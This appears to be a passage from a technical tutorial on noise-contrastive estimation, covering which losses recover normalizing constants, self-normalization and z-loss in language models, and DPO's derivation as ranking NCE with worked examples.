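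The noise must also cover the data, meaning that $p_n(y)>0$ wherever $p_d(y)>0$. If the noise never produces an outcome, the classifier's formula gives that outcome probability one of being real whatever its score, so the score has no effect on the loss. Gutmann and Hyvärinen's extreme example is a data distribution on the positive numbers with noise only on the negative ones. A parametric model still assigns a score to an uncovered outcome, but extrapolates it from other outcomes. Noise where there is no data does no harm, because the best score there falls toward minus infinity, the logarithm of zero.

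The theorem assumes unlimited data, so noise that gives an outcome a probability of $10^{-30}$ meets its condition, even though no training run would contain such a sample.

For parametric models, Gutmann and Hyvärinen prove that the estimates are consistent. As the data grow with $K$ fixed, they converge in probability to the true parameters, including the normalizing constant. The proof assumes that some parameter setting reproduces the data distribution, that the noise covers the data, that the average loss converges to its expected value uniformly over the parameters, and that a certain matrix has full rank. The rank condition ensures that moving the parameters in any direction changes the log-density to first order, which is a local form of the second part of the test.

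### Losses in which the constant cancels

In ranking NCE, the probability of drawing the candidates $y_0,\dots,y_K$ for an input $x$ with the real one in position $k$ is proportional to $p_d(y_k\mid x)$ times the noise probabilities of all the others. Dividing by the product of all $K+1$ noise probabilities gives the best classifier:

$$P(k\text{ is real}\mid x,y_0,\dots,y_K)=\frac{p_d(y_k\mid x)/p_n(y_k)}{\sum_{j=0}^{K}p_d(y_j\mid x)/p_n(y_j)}.$$

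The model's version has $\exp(s(x,y))$ in place of $p_d(y\mid x)$. A shift $c(x)$ in all the scores for an input cancels, so the solution is

$$s(x,y)=\log p_d(y\mid x)+c(x)$$

for any function $c$ of the input.

Ma and Collins prove that any other change to the scores alters the ranking probabilities. They consider a set that contains one candidate $y$ once and another candidate $y'$ in all the remaining places. The model's probability for $y$ then depends on the scores only through $s(x,y)-s(x,y')$. Two models with the same ranking probabilities must agree on every such difference, so their scores can differ only by a function of $x$.

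To recover probabilities, we must divide $\exp(s(x,y))$ by its sum over all outcomes $y$, which ranking NCE does not require during training. Computing this sum is feasible for a single next word but not for whole responses.

A free shift in the scores matters only if the model can represent it. Ma and Collins show that the ranking objective has a unique optimal parameter setting if and only if no other setting gives scores that differ from the true ones by a function $c(x)$ of the input alone. If the scores are log-probabilities from a softmax, their exponentials sum to one for every input, so the only possible shift is $c(x)=0$.

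The result also depends on the noise correction. Many versions of InfoNCE omit it and apply the softmax to the scores directly, without dividing by the noise probabilities. The optimal score is then $\log p_d(y\mid x)-\log p_n(y)+c(x)$, a log density ratio plus an unknown term. If two outcomes for the same $x$ both have probability 0.2 under the data but 0.05 and 0.4 under the noise, their optimal scores differ by $\log 8$, or about 2.1. Reading these scores as log-densities therefore favors outcomes that the noise rarely produced.

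Word2vec, a method for learning word vectors, trains a binary loss without the correction. Ma and Collins explain that if its noise follows overall word frequencies and the partition function is the same for every input, the product of two word vectors estimates, up to a constant, the log of the ratio between how often the words occur together and how often they would by chance.

Conditional NCE, despite its name, is a method for a single distribution. Ceylan and Gutmann (2018), in *Conditional Noise-Contrastive Estimation of Unnormalised Models*, make each noise sample by perturbing a real one, for instance by adding a little Gaussian noise to an image. The classifier sees the pair and has to tell which member is the original. If $p_c(y_2\mid y_1)$ is the probability that the perturbation turns $y_1$ into $y_2$, the model's log-odds that $y_1$ is the original are

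$$s(y_1)-s(y_2)+\log\frac{p_c(y_2\mid y_1)}{p_c(y_1\mid y_2)}.$$

A constant added to both scores cancels, so the optimum is $s(y)=\log p_d(y)$ plus an unknown constant. If the perturbation is symmetric, the last term is zero and there is no need to calculate noise probabilities. The method loses the constant in exchange for noise that resembles the data. On five-dimensional data concentrated around a ring, its estimation error was about a tenth that of ordinary NCE, whose Gaussian noise mostly fell in the empty middle.

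The theorem covers only pairs that the perturbation can produce. If the data form two clusters and no perturbation leads from one to the other, each cluster can have its own constant, and the loss contains no information about which cluster is more common. Gaussian perturbations can in principle reach any point, but small ones will almost never cross a wide gap in an actual sample.

Ceylan and Gutmann also show that for very small perturbations their loss becomes score matching, which fits the slope of the log-density. The slope of a constant is zero, so score matching cannot recover the constant either. But this limit assumes unlimited samples. *A Unified View on Learning Unnormalized Distributions via Noise-Contrastive Estimation* (Ryu, Shah and Wornell, 2024) shows that with a fixed number of perturbed samples, random error dominates the loss as the perturbations shrink. In a simulation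 with 10,000 draws from a normal distribution, the loss located the mean fairly well when the perturbations had a standard deviation of at least 0.01, or when each draw had many perturbed copies.

### One constant for many inputs

Dai and Du point out that the same scores can define a joint distribution over inputs and outputs or a conditional distribution of outputs given an input, and that only the partition function differs. Binary NCE with a single trainable constant $\gamma$ suits the joint case. For a conditional model, with its separate sum $Z(x)$ for each input, the optimum would require

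$$s(x,y)-\gamma=\log p_d(y\mid x)\quad\text{for all }x\text{ and }y.$$

Exponentiating and summing over $y$ gives $Z(x)=\exp(\gamma)$ for every input. Ma and Collins therefore assume, in proving that binary NCE is consistent, that some parameter setting both gives the right conditional distribution and makes all the partition functions equal. This assumption is demanding because it imposes a constraint for each input, while a model with $d$ parameters and one constant has only $d+1$ numbers to adjust. A vocabulary of 10,000 words allows $10^{12}$ three-word contexts.

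Their consistency theorem for ranking NCE requires only that some parameter setting give the right distribution after normalization, so the partition function may vary freely. Both theorems hold for any fixed $K$, even $K=1$. An older importance-sampling method for language models closely resembles ranking NCE, but its gradients are biased for finite $K$. Ranking NCE avoids this bias because, even with $K=1$, identifying the real sample among two candidates is a complete classification problem with its own exact optimum.

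A small counterexample shows what goes wrong when the partition functions differ. Two inputs, $x_1$ and $x_2$, are equally common, and each has two possible outputs. The model has two parameters, and its exponentiated score is $\theta_1$ for $(x_1,y_1)$ and $\theta_2$ for the other three pairs. The true values are $\theta_1=1$ and $\theta_2=3$, and the noise distribution picks each output half the time.

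| Input | Output | True $\exp(s)$ | True probability | Binary NCE estimate, $\exp(s-\gamma)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ | $y_1$ | 1 | 0.250 | 0.250 |
| $x_1$ | $y_2$ | 3 | 0.750 | 0.583 |
| $x_2$ | $y_1$ | 3 | 0.500 | 0.583 |
| $x_2$ | $y_2$ | 3 | 0.500 | 0.583 |

The partition functions are $1+3=4$ for $x_1$ and $3+3=6$ for $x_2$. Under binary NCE, the three pairs that share $\theta_2$ also share one estimated probability, although their true values are 0.75, 0.5 and 0.5. These pairs make up 7/8 of the real data and 3/4 of the noise, so the best classifier matches the pooled ratio of $\frac{7/8}{3/4}=\frac{7}{6}$. Multiplying this ratio by the noise probability of 1/2 gives an estimate of 7/12, or about 0.583. The same calculation for $(x_1,y_1)$ gives 1/4.

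The estimated odds of $y_1$ against $y_2$ for input $x_1$ are therefore $\frac{1/4}{7/12}=\frac{3}{7}$, when the true odds are $\frac{1}{3}$. The estimates for $x_1$ sum to 0.833, and normalizing them still gives $y_1$ a probability of 0.30 instead of 0.25. More data or noise samples wouldn't help either, since $K$ drops out of the calculation. The wrong assumption about the constant has caused an error in a probability ratio that ranking NCE would have estimated correctly. In its comparisons for $x_2$, the two outputs always have equal scores, so they give no information about the parameters. Its comparisons for $x_1$ depend only on $\theta_1/\theta_2$ and set it to 1/3.

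Giving each input its own constant fixes binary NCE, but it adds an extra parameter for every input. In the example, the constants would be $\log 4$ and $\log 6$, and the remaining estimates would be exact. Mnih and Teh's 2012 language model had such a parameter for every context, though in practice they set all the normalizers to one.

Ma and Collins measured both problems in simulations with 100 possible outputs, 16,000 training samples and 32 noise samples per training sample. They varied the number of distinct inputs from 100 to 400. Without a constant for each input, the KL divergence between the true distribution and the binary NCE estimate rose with the number of inputs, from 0.19 to 0.21, 0.24 and 0.26. With these constants, the divergence was much lower but still rose, because each new input added another constant to estimate. The errors of ranking NCE and maximum likelihood did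 not depend on the number of inputs.

Binary NCE has the better efficiency guarantee when its assumption holds. Ma and Collins compare each method's mean squared error in the large-sample limit with that of maximum likelihood, which is the lowest achievable under standard conditions. For large enough $K$, the gap is at most of order $1/K$ for binary NCE and $1/\sqrt{K}$ for ranking NCE. Cutting the bound to a tenth takes ten times as many noise samples with the binary loss and a hundred times as many with the ranking loss. These are upper bounds with unspecified constants, so they don't establish which method is more accurate at a particular $K$. If the partition functions differ and the model cannot absorb the difference, the binary estimate does not converge to the right answer.

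### Ranking with a fixed alternative

Binary and ranking NCE turn out to be two settings of one loss. Ryu, Yeddanapudi and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Predictive Coding Done Right for Mutual Information Estimation*, add one more possible answer to the ranking task: that all the candidates are noise. They call this extra class the anchor. Let $r(y)$ be the model's estimate of the density ratio $p_d(y)/p_n(y)$, and let $\nu$ be the weight of the anchor, which the user sets through the share of all-noise sets in training. For $m$ candidates, the classifier is

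$$P(k\text{ is real})=\frac{r(y_k)}{\nu+\sum_{j=1}^{m}r(y_j)},\qquad P(\text{none is real})=\frac{\nu}{\nu+\sum_{j=1}^{m}r(y_j)}.$$

With $\nu=0$ and at least two candidates, this loss is ranking NCE. With $\nu>0$ and one candidate, it is binary NCE. For example, if two candidates have ratios of 4 and 1, their probabilities under $\nu=0$ are 0.80 and 0.20, and tripling both ratios leaves them unchanged. Under $\nu=1$, the probabilities are 0.67 and 0.17, with 0.17 for "none". Tripling the ratios changes these to 0.75, 0.19 and 0.06, so the loss depends on the scale of the ratios. Ryu and colleagues prove that any positive $\nu$ recovers the ratio exactly, while $\nu=0$ recovers it only up to a factor, which may differ for each input in a conditional model.

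This suggests a quick way to apply the second part of the test. A shared constant cancels if every term in the classifier's formula contains an exponentiated score, but it affects the loss if some term has a fixed size, such as $\nu$ here or $Kp_n(y)$ in binary NCE.

Ma and Collins's counterexample still applies with an anchor, because the proof assumes that the model can represent the true ratio exactly, at the right level for every input. A large network may come close to this, but the two-parameter model above cannot. With a single candidate, the anchored loss is the same binary NCE that failed.

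The exact ratio is worth having for some uses and not for others, and Ryu and colleagues tested both kinds. Mutual information, which measures how much one variable reveals about another, is an average of log density ratios, so an unknown factor in the ratios makes a direct calculation wrong. On test problems with Gaussian data, images and text, where the known values ranged from 2 to 10 bits, the anchored loss tracked the true values most closely of the methods they compared. They also used estimated ratios to predict which pairs of proteins interact, applying one threshold to all pairs. For pairs of signaling molecules and receptors, the area under the ROC curve (1 is perfect, 0.5 is chance) was 0.97 with the anchored loss and 0.95 with binary NCE. For kinase enzymes and their targets, it was 0.80 against 0.77, a difference smaller than the variation between runs. They could not include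 plain ranking NCE in this test because its scores are not comparable across inputs.

For learning image features, however, the anchor made no useful difference. A simple classifier trained on the learned features of CIFAR-100 images was right 65.98 percent of the time with plain InfoNCE and 65.74 percent with the anchor. Binary NCE reached only 61.69 percent, so having many candidates seems to matter more here than recovering the constant.

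The same experiment shows that a loss with the right optimum can still train poorly. In theory, replacing cross-entropy with any other strictly proper scoring rule, a loss whose average is lowest only at the true class probabilities, doesn't change what an anchored loss recovers. But when the researchers used the spherical score, which is one such rule, accuracy fell to 4.33 percent. They attribute the collapse to how the optimization proceeded.

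The 2024 paper by Ryu and colleagues covers a wider family of losses for a single distribution. Some learn the constant as a parameter, as Gutmann and Hyvärinen did. Others first divide the model by a normalizer calculated from noise samples, so any constant cancels and only the distribution's shape remains. The paper proves that, for one large group of these losses, both approaches give the same estimates of all the other parameters, even on finite data. So leaving out the constant need not make the rest of the model worse, at least where a single constant is enough.

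The paper also gives finite-sample guarantees, which most of these estimators lacked. For models whose log-density is linear in a set of bounded features, the error of their suitably regularized versions shrinks as $1/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of samples. The constant factor can grow exponentially with the size of the allowed parameter range, so a consistent method may still need an impractical amount of data.

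The table lists what each loss recovers with unlimited data. Every result requires a model that can represent the true distribution and a loss that includes the noise correction.

| Loss | Quantity recovered | Shift left free | Further condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binary NCE, single distribution | $\log p_d(y)$ | None | Noise covers the data and has known, normalized probabilities |
| Binary NCE, conditional, one shared constant | $\log p_d(y\mid x)$ | None | As above, and $Z(x)$ is the same for all inputs |
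| Binary NCE, conditional, one constant per input | $\log p_d(y\mid x)$ | None | As in the first row, with enough data to estimate every constant |
| Ranking NCE | $\log p_d(y\mid x)+c(x)$ | Any function of the input | Noise covers the data; probabilities need explicit normalization |
| Conditional NCE | $\log p_d(y)+c$ | One constant | Perturbations link all parts of the data |
| Ranking NCE with an anchor | $\log p_d(y\mid x)$ | None | As in the first row, and the model can represent the right level for every input |

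## Checking whether a model normalizes itself

Binary NCE with one shared constant requires the partition function to be the same for every input, and early neural language models seemed to meet this condition on their own. In *A fast and simple algorithm for training neural probabilistic language models*, Mnih and Teh (2012) used binary NCE to train models that predict the next word from the preceding words (the context). They were surprised to find that the models performed just as well with every context's normalizing constant fixed at one as with learned constants.

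Mnih and Teh's model of the Penn Treebank, a standard collection of English text, had a vocabulary of 10,000 words and used two-word contexts. That gives 100 million possible contexts, each with its own constraint that the model's probabilities sum to one, against about 2 million parameters. Mnih and Teh guessed that having so many free parameters makes the constraints easy to meet. This is plausible for the fewer than one million contexts in the training text, but it doesn't explain why the sums should be right in new contexts.

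Their results also did not show that the sums were right. They measured perplexity, the exponential of the average negative log-probability per word, for which lower is better. With 25 noise samples per word, NCE reached 163.1 after 1.5 hours of training, while maximum likelihood reached 163.5 after 21 hours. But they divided the scores by their exact sum before calculating perplexity, so the comparison depends only on the differences between scores in the same context. *Pragmatic Neural Language Modelling in Machine Translation* (2014) notes that users of such a model still have to normalize it to get valid probabilities.

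The number of parameters doesn't determine whether a model can normalize itself, as two small examples in *On the accuracy of self-normalized log-linear models* (Andreas, Rabinovich and colleagues, 2015) show. In both, the output $y$ is $1$ or $-1$. In the first, the input $x$ is $\log 2$ or $-\log 2$, and the score is $xy+\log 0.4$. The exponentiated scores are 0.8 and 0.2 for one input and 0.2 and 0.8 for the other, so they sum to one for both inputs. In the second, the inputs are $(1,0)$, $(0,1)$ and $(1,1)$, and the score is $ax_1y+bx_2y+c$. The partition function is $2e^c\cosh(ax_1+bx_2)$, which is the same for all three inputs only if $a=b=0$. This model has as many parameters as inputs, but it can normalize itself only if it gives both outputs probability 0.5 for every input.

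### What follows from accurate scores

Goldberger and Melamud (2018), in *Self-Normalization Properties of Language Modeling*, give a condition under which the partition function must be close to one. For a context $x$, let $d(y)=s(x,y)-\log p_d(y\mid x)$ be the error in the score of word $y$, measured against its true log-probability. Their theorem is that if

$$\log\sum_y p_d(y\mid x)\exp|d(y)|\le\varepsilon,$$

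then $|\log Z(x)|\le\varepsilon$.

The proof begins by writing the partition function as an average over the true distribution:

$$Z(x)=\sum_y\exp(s(x,y))=\sum_y p_d(y\mid x)\exp(d(y)).$$

Replacing $d(y)$ with $|d(y)|$ can only increase the sum, so $\log Z(x)\le\varepsilon$. For the lower bound, the logarithm of an average is at least the average of the logarithms (Jensen's inequality), so $\log Z(x)\ge\sum_y p_d(y\mid x)\,d(y)$. The right-hand side is at least $-\sum_y p_d(y\mid x)\,|d(y)|$, which is at least $-\varepsilon$ by the same inequality. Therefore $\log Z(x)\ge-\varepsilon$.

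If every score is within 0.1 of the true log-probability, the partition function lies between 0.90 and 1.11. Errors on rare words can have a surprisingly large effect. Suppose several thousand unlikely words have a total probability of 0.01, and the model scores each of them 4 too high. Their contribution to the sum grows from 0.01 to 0.55, and $\log Z(x)$ becomes 0.43 even if all the other scores are perfect.

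The theorem assumes that the scores are accurate, and no training loss guarantees this. In Ma and Collins's two-parameter counterexample, the log partition functions under binary NCE stay at −0.18 and 0.15 even with unlimited data, and the theorem holds only with $\varepsilon$ at about 0.19 and 0.15. Knowing $\varepsilon$ in a real case would require the true probabilities.

The converse of the theorem is false. If a model swaps the correct log-probabilities of "Canberra" and "Sydney", or gives every word the same probability, its partition function is still one. A partition function close to one is therefore no evidence that the individual probabilities are right.

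Goldberger and Melamud also prove a version for all contexts together, but it bounds only the average of $\log Z(x)$. Large positive and negative values can cancel in that average, as they nearly do in the counterexample, where the average is −0.01.

### Measuring the mean and the spread

Theory leaves $\varepsilon$ unknown, so in practice we can compute the exact sum for a sample of held-out contexts. Goldberger and Melamud report the mean of $\log Z(x)$ over contexts and its standard deviation, which we call the spread. They trained LSTMs, a type of recurrent network common at the time, in several sizes on the Penn Treebank, with either binary NCE or an ordinary softmax.

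| Units per layer | Softmax mean | Softmax spread | NCE mean | NCE spread | NCE perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 2.29 | 0.97 | −0.18 | 0.11 | 267.6 |
| 100 | 3.03 | 1.52 | −0.19 | 0.17 | 150.9 |
| 300 | 3.77 | 1.98 | −0.15 | 0.29 | 100.1 |
| 650 | 4.36 | 2.31 | −0.17 | 0.37 | 87.4 |

At 650 units the softmax model had a perplexity of 87.3, practically the same as the NCE model's, but the two models' raw scores differ greatly in how closely they approximate log probabilities. A spread of 0.37 corresponds to a factor of about 1.4 in the estimated probability, and a spread of 2.31 to a factor of 10. All the models started with sums close to one because the researchers set the initial output biases to minus the log of the vocabulary size. The softmax models' sums drifted away from one during training because nothing in their loss kept them there.

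A nonzero mean is easy to correct by computing it on validation data and subtracting it from every score, which divides all the estimated probabilities by the same number. After this correction, the NCE model's mean on the test set was −0.004. The spread is harder to remove because it comes from errors that vary from context to context. Removing them requires computing the exact $\log Z(x)$ for each context, which self-normalization was supposed to avoid.

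Perplexity calculated from the raw scores does not measure the spread of $\log Z(x)$. The average raw score equals the average log-probability plus the average of $\log Z(x)$, so when the average of $\log Z(x)$ is close to zero, perplexity is nearly the same with or without normalization, however large the spread. In one of Goldberger and Melamud's tests on Wikipedia text, a model with a spread of 0.74 had a perplexity of 185.7 with exact normalization and 189.1 without it.

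The spread doesn't affect the ranking of candidate words in one context, but it can change the ranking of sentences, because their scores add up terms from different contexts. Goldberger and Melamud tested sentence ranking on 1,040 sentences, each with a missing word and five options. Skipping normalization lowered the softmax model's accuracy by only 2.0 to 2.3 percentage points, even though its spread on these sentences was above 1. For the NCE and penalized models, whose spreads were 0.10 to 0.17, accuracy changed by between −0.7 and +1.1 points.

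The larger models in the table had much better perplexities, so their probabilities were presumably closer to the true ones, yet their partition functions varied more. This is the opposite of what the theorem might lead one to expect, and it counts against Mnih and Teh's guess that having many parameters makes self-normalization easy. Goldberger and Melamud traced part of the variation to contexts where the next word is almost certain, such as "The United" (followed by "States"). These contexts often had unusually high values of $\log Z(x)$, and larger models make more such confident predictions. For NCE, the correlation between $\log Z(x)$ and the entropy (uncertainty) of the prediction strengthened from −0.33 at 30 units to −0.50 at 650. They think these predictions explain only some of the effect.

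### Penalizing the log partition function

A more direct approach is to add the requirement to the loss. Devlin, Zbib and colleagues (2014), in *Fast and Robust Neural Network Joint Models for Statistical Machine Translation*, trained a softmax model to maximize

$$\log p_\theta(y\mid x)-\alpha\,(\log Z(x))^2,$$

where $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty. The penalty concerns the sum over all words in one context, unlike the terms that some preference losses add for the probabilities of a pair of responses. It fixes the constant that the likelihood leaves free. If the network could add any function of the context to its scores, the penalty would cost nothing: subtracting $\log Z(x)$ from every score would bring the penalty to zero without changing a single probability. Any loss of accuracy therefore comes from the limits of the network or of its training.

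Devlin and colleagues wanted to make their translation system faster. It looked up about 1,200 word probabilities per source word, and each lookup required a sum over 32,000 words. Using raw scores instead made lookups about 15 times faster. Training still required the full sum, but they considered training fast enough.

| $\alpha$ | Average size of $\log Z$ | Average log-likelihood |
|---|---|---|
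| 0 | 5.02 | −1.82 |
| 0.01 | 1.35 | −1.81 |
| 0.1 | 0.68 | −1.83 |
| 1 | 0.28 | −1.91 |

They chose $\alpha=0.1$. They saw being able to control how closely the model normalizes itself as an advantage over NCE, which trains faster but has no setting for this.

Goldberger and Melamud found a similar trade-off on the Penn Treebank at 650 units. Raising $\alpha$ from 0.1 to 1 and then 10 reduced the spread from 0.43 to 0.18 and then 0.071, while perplexity rose from 85.0 to 86.3 and then 99.5. The weakest penalty gave a better perplexity than plain softmax (87.3), so adding a penalty does not always worsen perplexity, but the last increase in $\alpha$ raised it by 13.2.

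Andreas and Klein (2015), in *When and why are log-linear models self-normalizing?*, proposed a cheaper version that avoids most of the sums during training. As Goldberger and Melamud describe it, the method leaves $\log Z(x)$ out of the likelihood and computes the penalty for only a sample of the contexts:

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in D}s(x,y)-\frac{\alpha}{\gamma}\sum_{x\in D'}(\log Z(x))^2,$$

where $D'$ contains a fraction $\gamma$ of the training data $D$. Andreas and Klein justified the sampling by proving that if a model is exactly normalized on a dense set of contexts, so that every context is close to one in the set, then $\log Z(x)$ is small on average everywhere.

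Without the $\log Z(x)$ in the likelihood, raising all the scores increases the first sum, and only the penalty limits them. Adding a small constant $c$ to the scores in a context increases the first sum by $c$ and the penalty by about $2\alpha c\log Z(x)$, so the two balance at $\log Z(x)=1/(2\alpha)$. For $\alpha=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$ this predicts 5 and 0.5, and Goldberger and Melamud measured means of 6.14 and 0.45 on the Penn Treebank. Subtraction can remove this offset, but the models also predicted words poorly. With a tenth of the contexts sampled, their perplexities ranged from 117.5 to 209.5, and on Wikipedia text most settings failed altogether. Adding the sampled penalty to binary NCE worked much better. With $\alpha=10$ it reduced the spread of the NCE model's $\log Z(x)$ from 0.37 to 0.17, while perplexity rose from 87.4 to 89.8.

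### When normalization costs accuracy

Andreas and colleagues analyzed the cost for log-linear models, whose scores are weighted sums of fixed features. Let $\hat\eta$ be the weights that maximize the likelihood, let $R$ be the largest possible length of a feature vector, and let $\delta$ be the permitted root-mean-square size of $\log Z(x)$. With unlimited data, requiring this degree of normalization lowers the average log-likelihood by at most

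$$\left(1-\frac{\delta}{R\,\|\hat\eta\|}\right)\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathrm{KL}(p_{\hat\eta}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\text{uniform})\big].$$

The proof multiplies all the weights by $t=\delta/(R\|\hat\eta\|)$. The scores are then so small that every log partition function is within $\delta$ of the log of the number of outputs, a constant that the model can absorb. Because the log-likelihood is concave in the weights, the scaled model keeps at least a fraction $t$ of the original model's log-likelihood advantage over uniform guessing. The loss is therefore small when the original predictions are nearly uniform.

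The loss in likelihood is also small at the other extreme, when every input has one clearly best output. Shrinking the weights then changes the predictions very little, and the bound on the loss falls exponentially as $\delta$ grows. The difficult cases are mixtures, in which the model should be confident about some inputs and uncertain about others. In experiments on synthetic data, the loss first rose and then fell as the researchers varied the predictions from nearly uniform to nearly certain.

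Andreas and colleagues' proof that some distributions are hard to normalize suggests the reason. In a classifier whose scores are linear in the input, the only score shifts that leave the probabilities unchanged are also linear in the input. But when a prediction is confident, $\log Z(x)$ is close to the highest score, which bends wherever the best output changes, and a linear shift cannot cancel these bends. For one family of weights, they show that the remaining variance grows roughly with the square of the weights' size.

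Text is a mixture of this kind, since the next word is much easier to predict after "The United" than after "the". This fits the correlation between $\log Z(x)$ and entropy that Goldberger and Melamud later found. However, the bounds apply directly to a neural network only if just its last layer is retrained. A network that can adjust its earlier layers may be able to follow the bends, which would help explain why self-normalization worked better in practice than the linear theory suggests.

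### The comparison on the Penn Treebank

Ma and Collins compared maximum likelihood, ranking NCE and binary NCE on the same corpus, again with two-layer LSTMs. Test perplexities are below, with 1,600 noise samples for the NCE losses. The penalty is the square of $\log Z(x)$. They estimated the sum in $Z(x)$ from noise samples, using a tenth as many samples as there are words in the vocabulary.

| Loss | 200 units | 650 units | 1,500 units |
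|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum likelihood | 111.5 | 82.7 | 78.4 |
| Ranking NCE | 110.6 | 81.7 | 77.5 |
| Binary NCE | 104.8 | 81.5 | 75.9 |
| Maximum likelihood with penalty | 105.4 | 79.9 | 77.0 |
| Ranking NCE with penalty | 105.4 | 79.8 | 75.0 |
| Binary NCE with penalty | 104.8 | 82.5 | 75.7 |

Without the penalty, binary NCE had the lowest perplexity at every size, although its consistency condition is more demanding than that of ranking NCE. Ma and Collins conclude that the networks were flexible enough to come close to normalizing themselves. With the penalty, ranking NCE overtook binary NCE on the two larger models but remained slightly behind on the smallest. Penalized maximum likelihood beat binary NCE only at 650 units.

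These perplexities use exactly normalized probabilities, which adding the same constant to every score doesn't change. The penalty must therefore have improved them by steering the shared weights toward better score differences. It acted as a regularizer, a term that improves predictions on new text by restricting the model. The same may be true of binary NCE, whose loss also restricts the sum.

### The same penalty in current training

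The softmax layers of current language models already normalize the probabilities, but developers still use the term $\lambda(\log Z)^2$, now called z-loss, to keep training stable rather than to save computation. They usually set $\lambda=10^{-4}$, a thousandth of the value that Devlin and colleagues chose. Google used z-loss for PaLM, a large language model from 2022, and *Output Embedding Centering for Stable LLM Pretraining* (Stollenwerk, Lokrantz and Hertzberg, 2026) lists OLMo and Chameleon among the later models that adopted it. *The Role of Quantization in Loss Spikes* (Chen, Somasundaram and colleagues, 2026) reports that the latest training recipe from Marin, an open project, also includes it, and that results in the project's tests were substantially worse without it. *Purrception* (2025) reports that a penalty of $10^{-5}(\log Z)^2$ prevented training from diverging in an image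 generator with a softmax output.

Adding the same number to every logit (an input to the softmax) would not change the probabilities in exact arithmetic, but computers round numbers, and larger numbers lose more detail. Stollenwerk and colleagues give an example with one logit of 128.5 and ten of 128. The word with the higher logit should have a probability of 0.142. But between 128 and 256, bfloat16, a 16-bit format common in training, can represent only whole numbers, so 128.5 becomes 128 and the probability falls to 0.091. If all the logits were 128 lower, the format would represent them exactly.

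Chen and colleagues attribute the growth of the logits to AdamW, the usual training algorithm. The cross-entropy gradients for the output layer sum to zero over the vocabulary, so plain gradient steps don't change the average logit for a given internal state. AdamW rescales each gradient by its recent size, which depends on how frequent the word is, so its steps no longer sum to zero and the average drifts. In tests with 28-million-parameter models at a high learning rate, runs with a bfloat16 output layer eventually broke down, while runs with a 32-bit output layer remained stable even though their logits also grew. Adding z-loss kept the rounding error small and prevented the breakdown in all five repetitions. Chen and colleagues caution that failures in larger models at normal learning rates may differ.

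Centering the output vectors may be a better remedy than z-loss. After each training step, Stollenwerk and colleagues subtract the average output vector from every word's output vector, which sets the average logit to zero and leaves the probabilities unchanged. In their experiments on models with up to 221 million parameters, some runs with z-loss still diverged at the highest learning rates, and centering was more stable at every size when the input and output layers had separate weights. Google's Gemma 2 instead uses a smooth function to keep each logit between −30 and 30.

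Ordinary training does little to constrain the shift. Kim (2026), in *Z-Loss Backward Geometry in Dense Output Heads and Sparse Routers*, measured the average logit in several older language models and found a 99th-percentile magnitude of 264 for the smallest GPT-2 and 8.5 for GPT-2 Large. Centering the output layer reduced the average logit to nearly zero and left both models' perplexities unchanged to two decimal places.

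Kim then trained the smallest GPT-2 further, with and without a z-loss of strength $10^{-4}$, and perplexity hardly differed (21.07 with it, 21.05 without). This z-loss penalized the distance of $\log Z$ from the log of the vocabulary size, about 10.8, whereas most developers use a target of zero. The reported penalties imply a typical distance of about 34 without z-loss and 5 with it. A distance of 5 is small enough to reduce rounding errors, but it still corresponds to a factor of about 150 in the partition function. The raw logits would therefore be badly wrong as log-densities, even after correcting for the target, so a model trained with z-loss still needs a softmax.

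## Applying the check to direct preference optimization

DPO trains language models that are normalized by a softmax layer, so they avoid the errors in $\log Z(x)$ that affect self-normalized models. But DPO uses a ranking loss, and ranking losses leave a constant free for each input. We can use the same two-part check to find out whether that constant is still free in DPO.

### Ranking NCE with one noise sample

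In ranking NCE with $K=1$, one of two responses comes from the target distribution and the other from the noise distribution. Let the target be the optimal policy $\pi^*$ and the noise be the reference model. The best classifier is then

$$P(y_1\text{ is from }\pi^*\mid x,y_1,y_2)=\frac{\pi^*(y_1\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_1\mid x)}{\sum_{j=1}^{2}\pi^*(y_j\mid x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_j\mid x)}=\sigma\left(\frac{r(x,y_1)-r(x,y_2)}{\beta}\right).$$

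The second step uses $\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}=\exp(r/\beta)/Z(x)$, and $Z(x)$ cancels. Replacing $\pi^*$ with the trainable model $\pi_\theta$ gives the sigmoid of a difference between two log-ratios. The negative logarithm of this sigmoid is the DPO loss with $\beta=1$. For other values of $\beta$, DPO multiplies the log-ratios by $\beta$.

*Noise Contrastive Alignment of Language Models with Explicit Rewards* (Chen, He and colleagues, 2024) derives DPO as a special case of a loss called InfoNCA. InfoNCA takes $K$ responses with known rewards and trains the model to identify the one from $\pi^*$. The training target for response $i$ is its share $\exp(r_i/\alpha)/\sum_j\exp(r_j/\alpha)$, where $\alpha$ is a temperature. With two responses, the better response's share approaches 1 as $\alpha$ approaches zero, and the loss becomes the DPO loss for a single label. If many annotators label the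 same pair and follow the Bradley-Terry model, their average label equals the share at $\alpha=1$. The optimal score is $r/\alpha+C(x)$ for an arbitrary function $C$, as we would expect from a ranking loss.

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Optimization via Contrastive Divergence*, start from maximum likelihood instead. Their model is proportional to $\mu(y\mid x)\,(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\text{ref}})^\beta$, where $\mu$ is the distribution that supplies the dispreferred responses. Its normalizing constant is a sum over all responses, which they estimate from one observed response and $M$ samples from $\mu$. With $M=1$ this gives the DPO loss, so they interpret the dispreferred response as a sample for estimating a normalizing constant. (They use this to argue for particular ways of sampling dispreferred responses.)

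In the simplest case, however, where $\mu=\pi_{\text{ref}}$ and $\beta=1$, we don't need to estimate the normalizing constant, because the model is $\pi_\theta$ and its normalizer is one. If we had samples from $\pi^*$, we could then fit the model by ordinary fine-tuning, without dispreferred responses. DPO needs dispreferred responses because we don't have those samples.

### Where preferred responses differ from samples of the optimal policy

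Chen, Liu and colleagues note that a preferred response can substitute for a sample from $\pi^*$. However, the two have different distributions. In the earlier example, responses A, B and C have rewards of 0, 1.386 and 0.693, and $\beta=1$. We assume that the reference model generates both responses in every pair and that annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model.

| Distribution | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
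| Reference model | 0.400 | 0.300 | 0.300 |
| Preferred responses | 0.288 | 0.402 | 0.310 |
| Optimal policy $\pi^*$ | 0.182 | 0.545 | 0.273 |

Choosing the winner of a pair can at most double a response's share, while $\pi^*$ can multiply it by any factor. Fine-tuning on the preferred responses alone would therefore converge to the middle row and raise the probability of C, which $\pi^*$ lowers.

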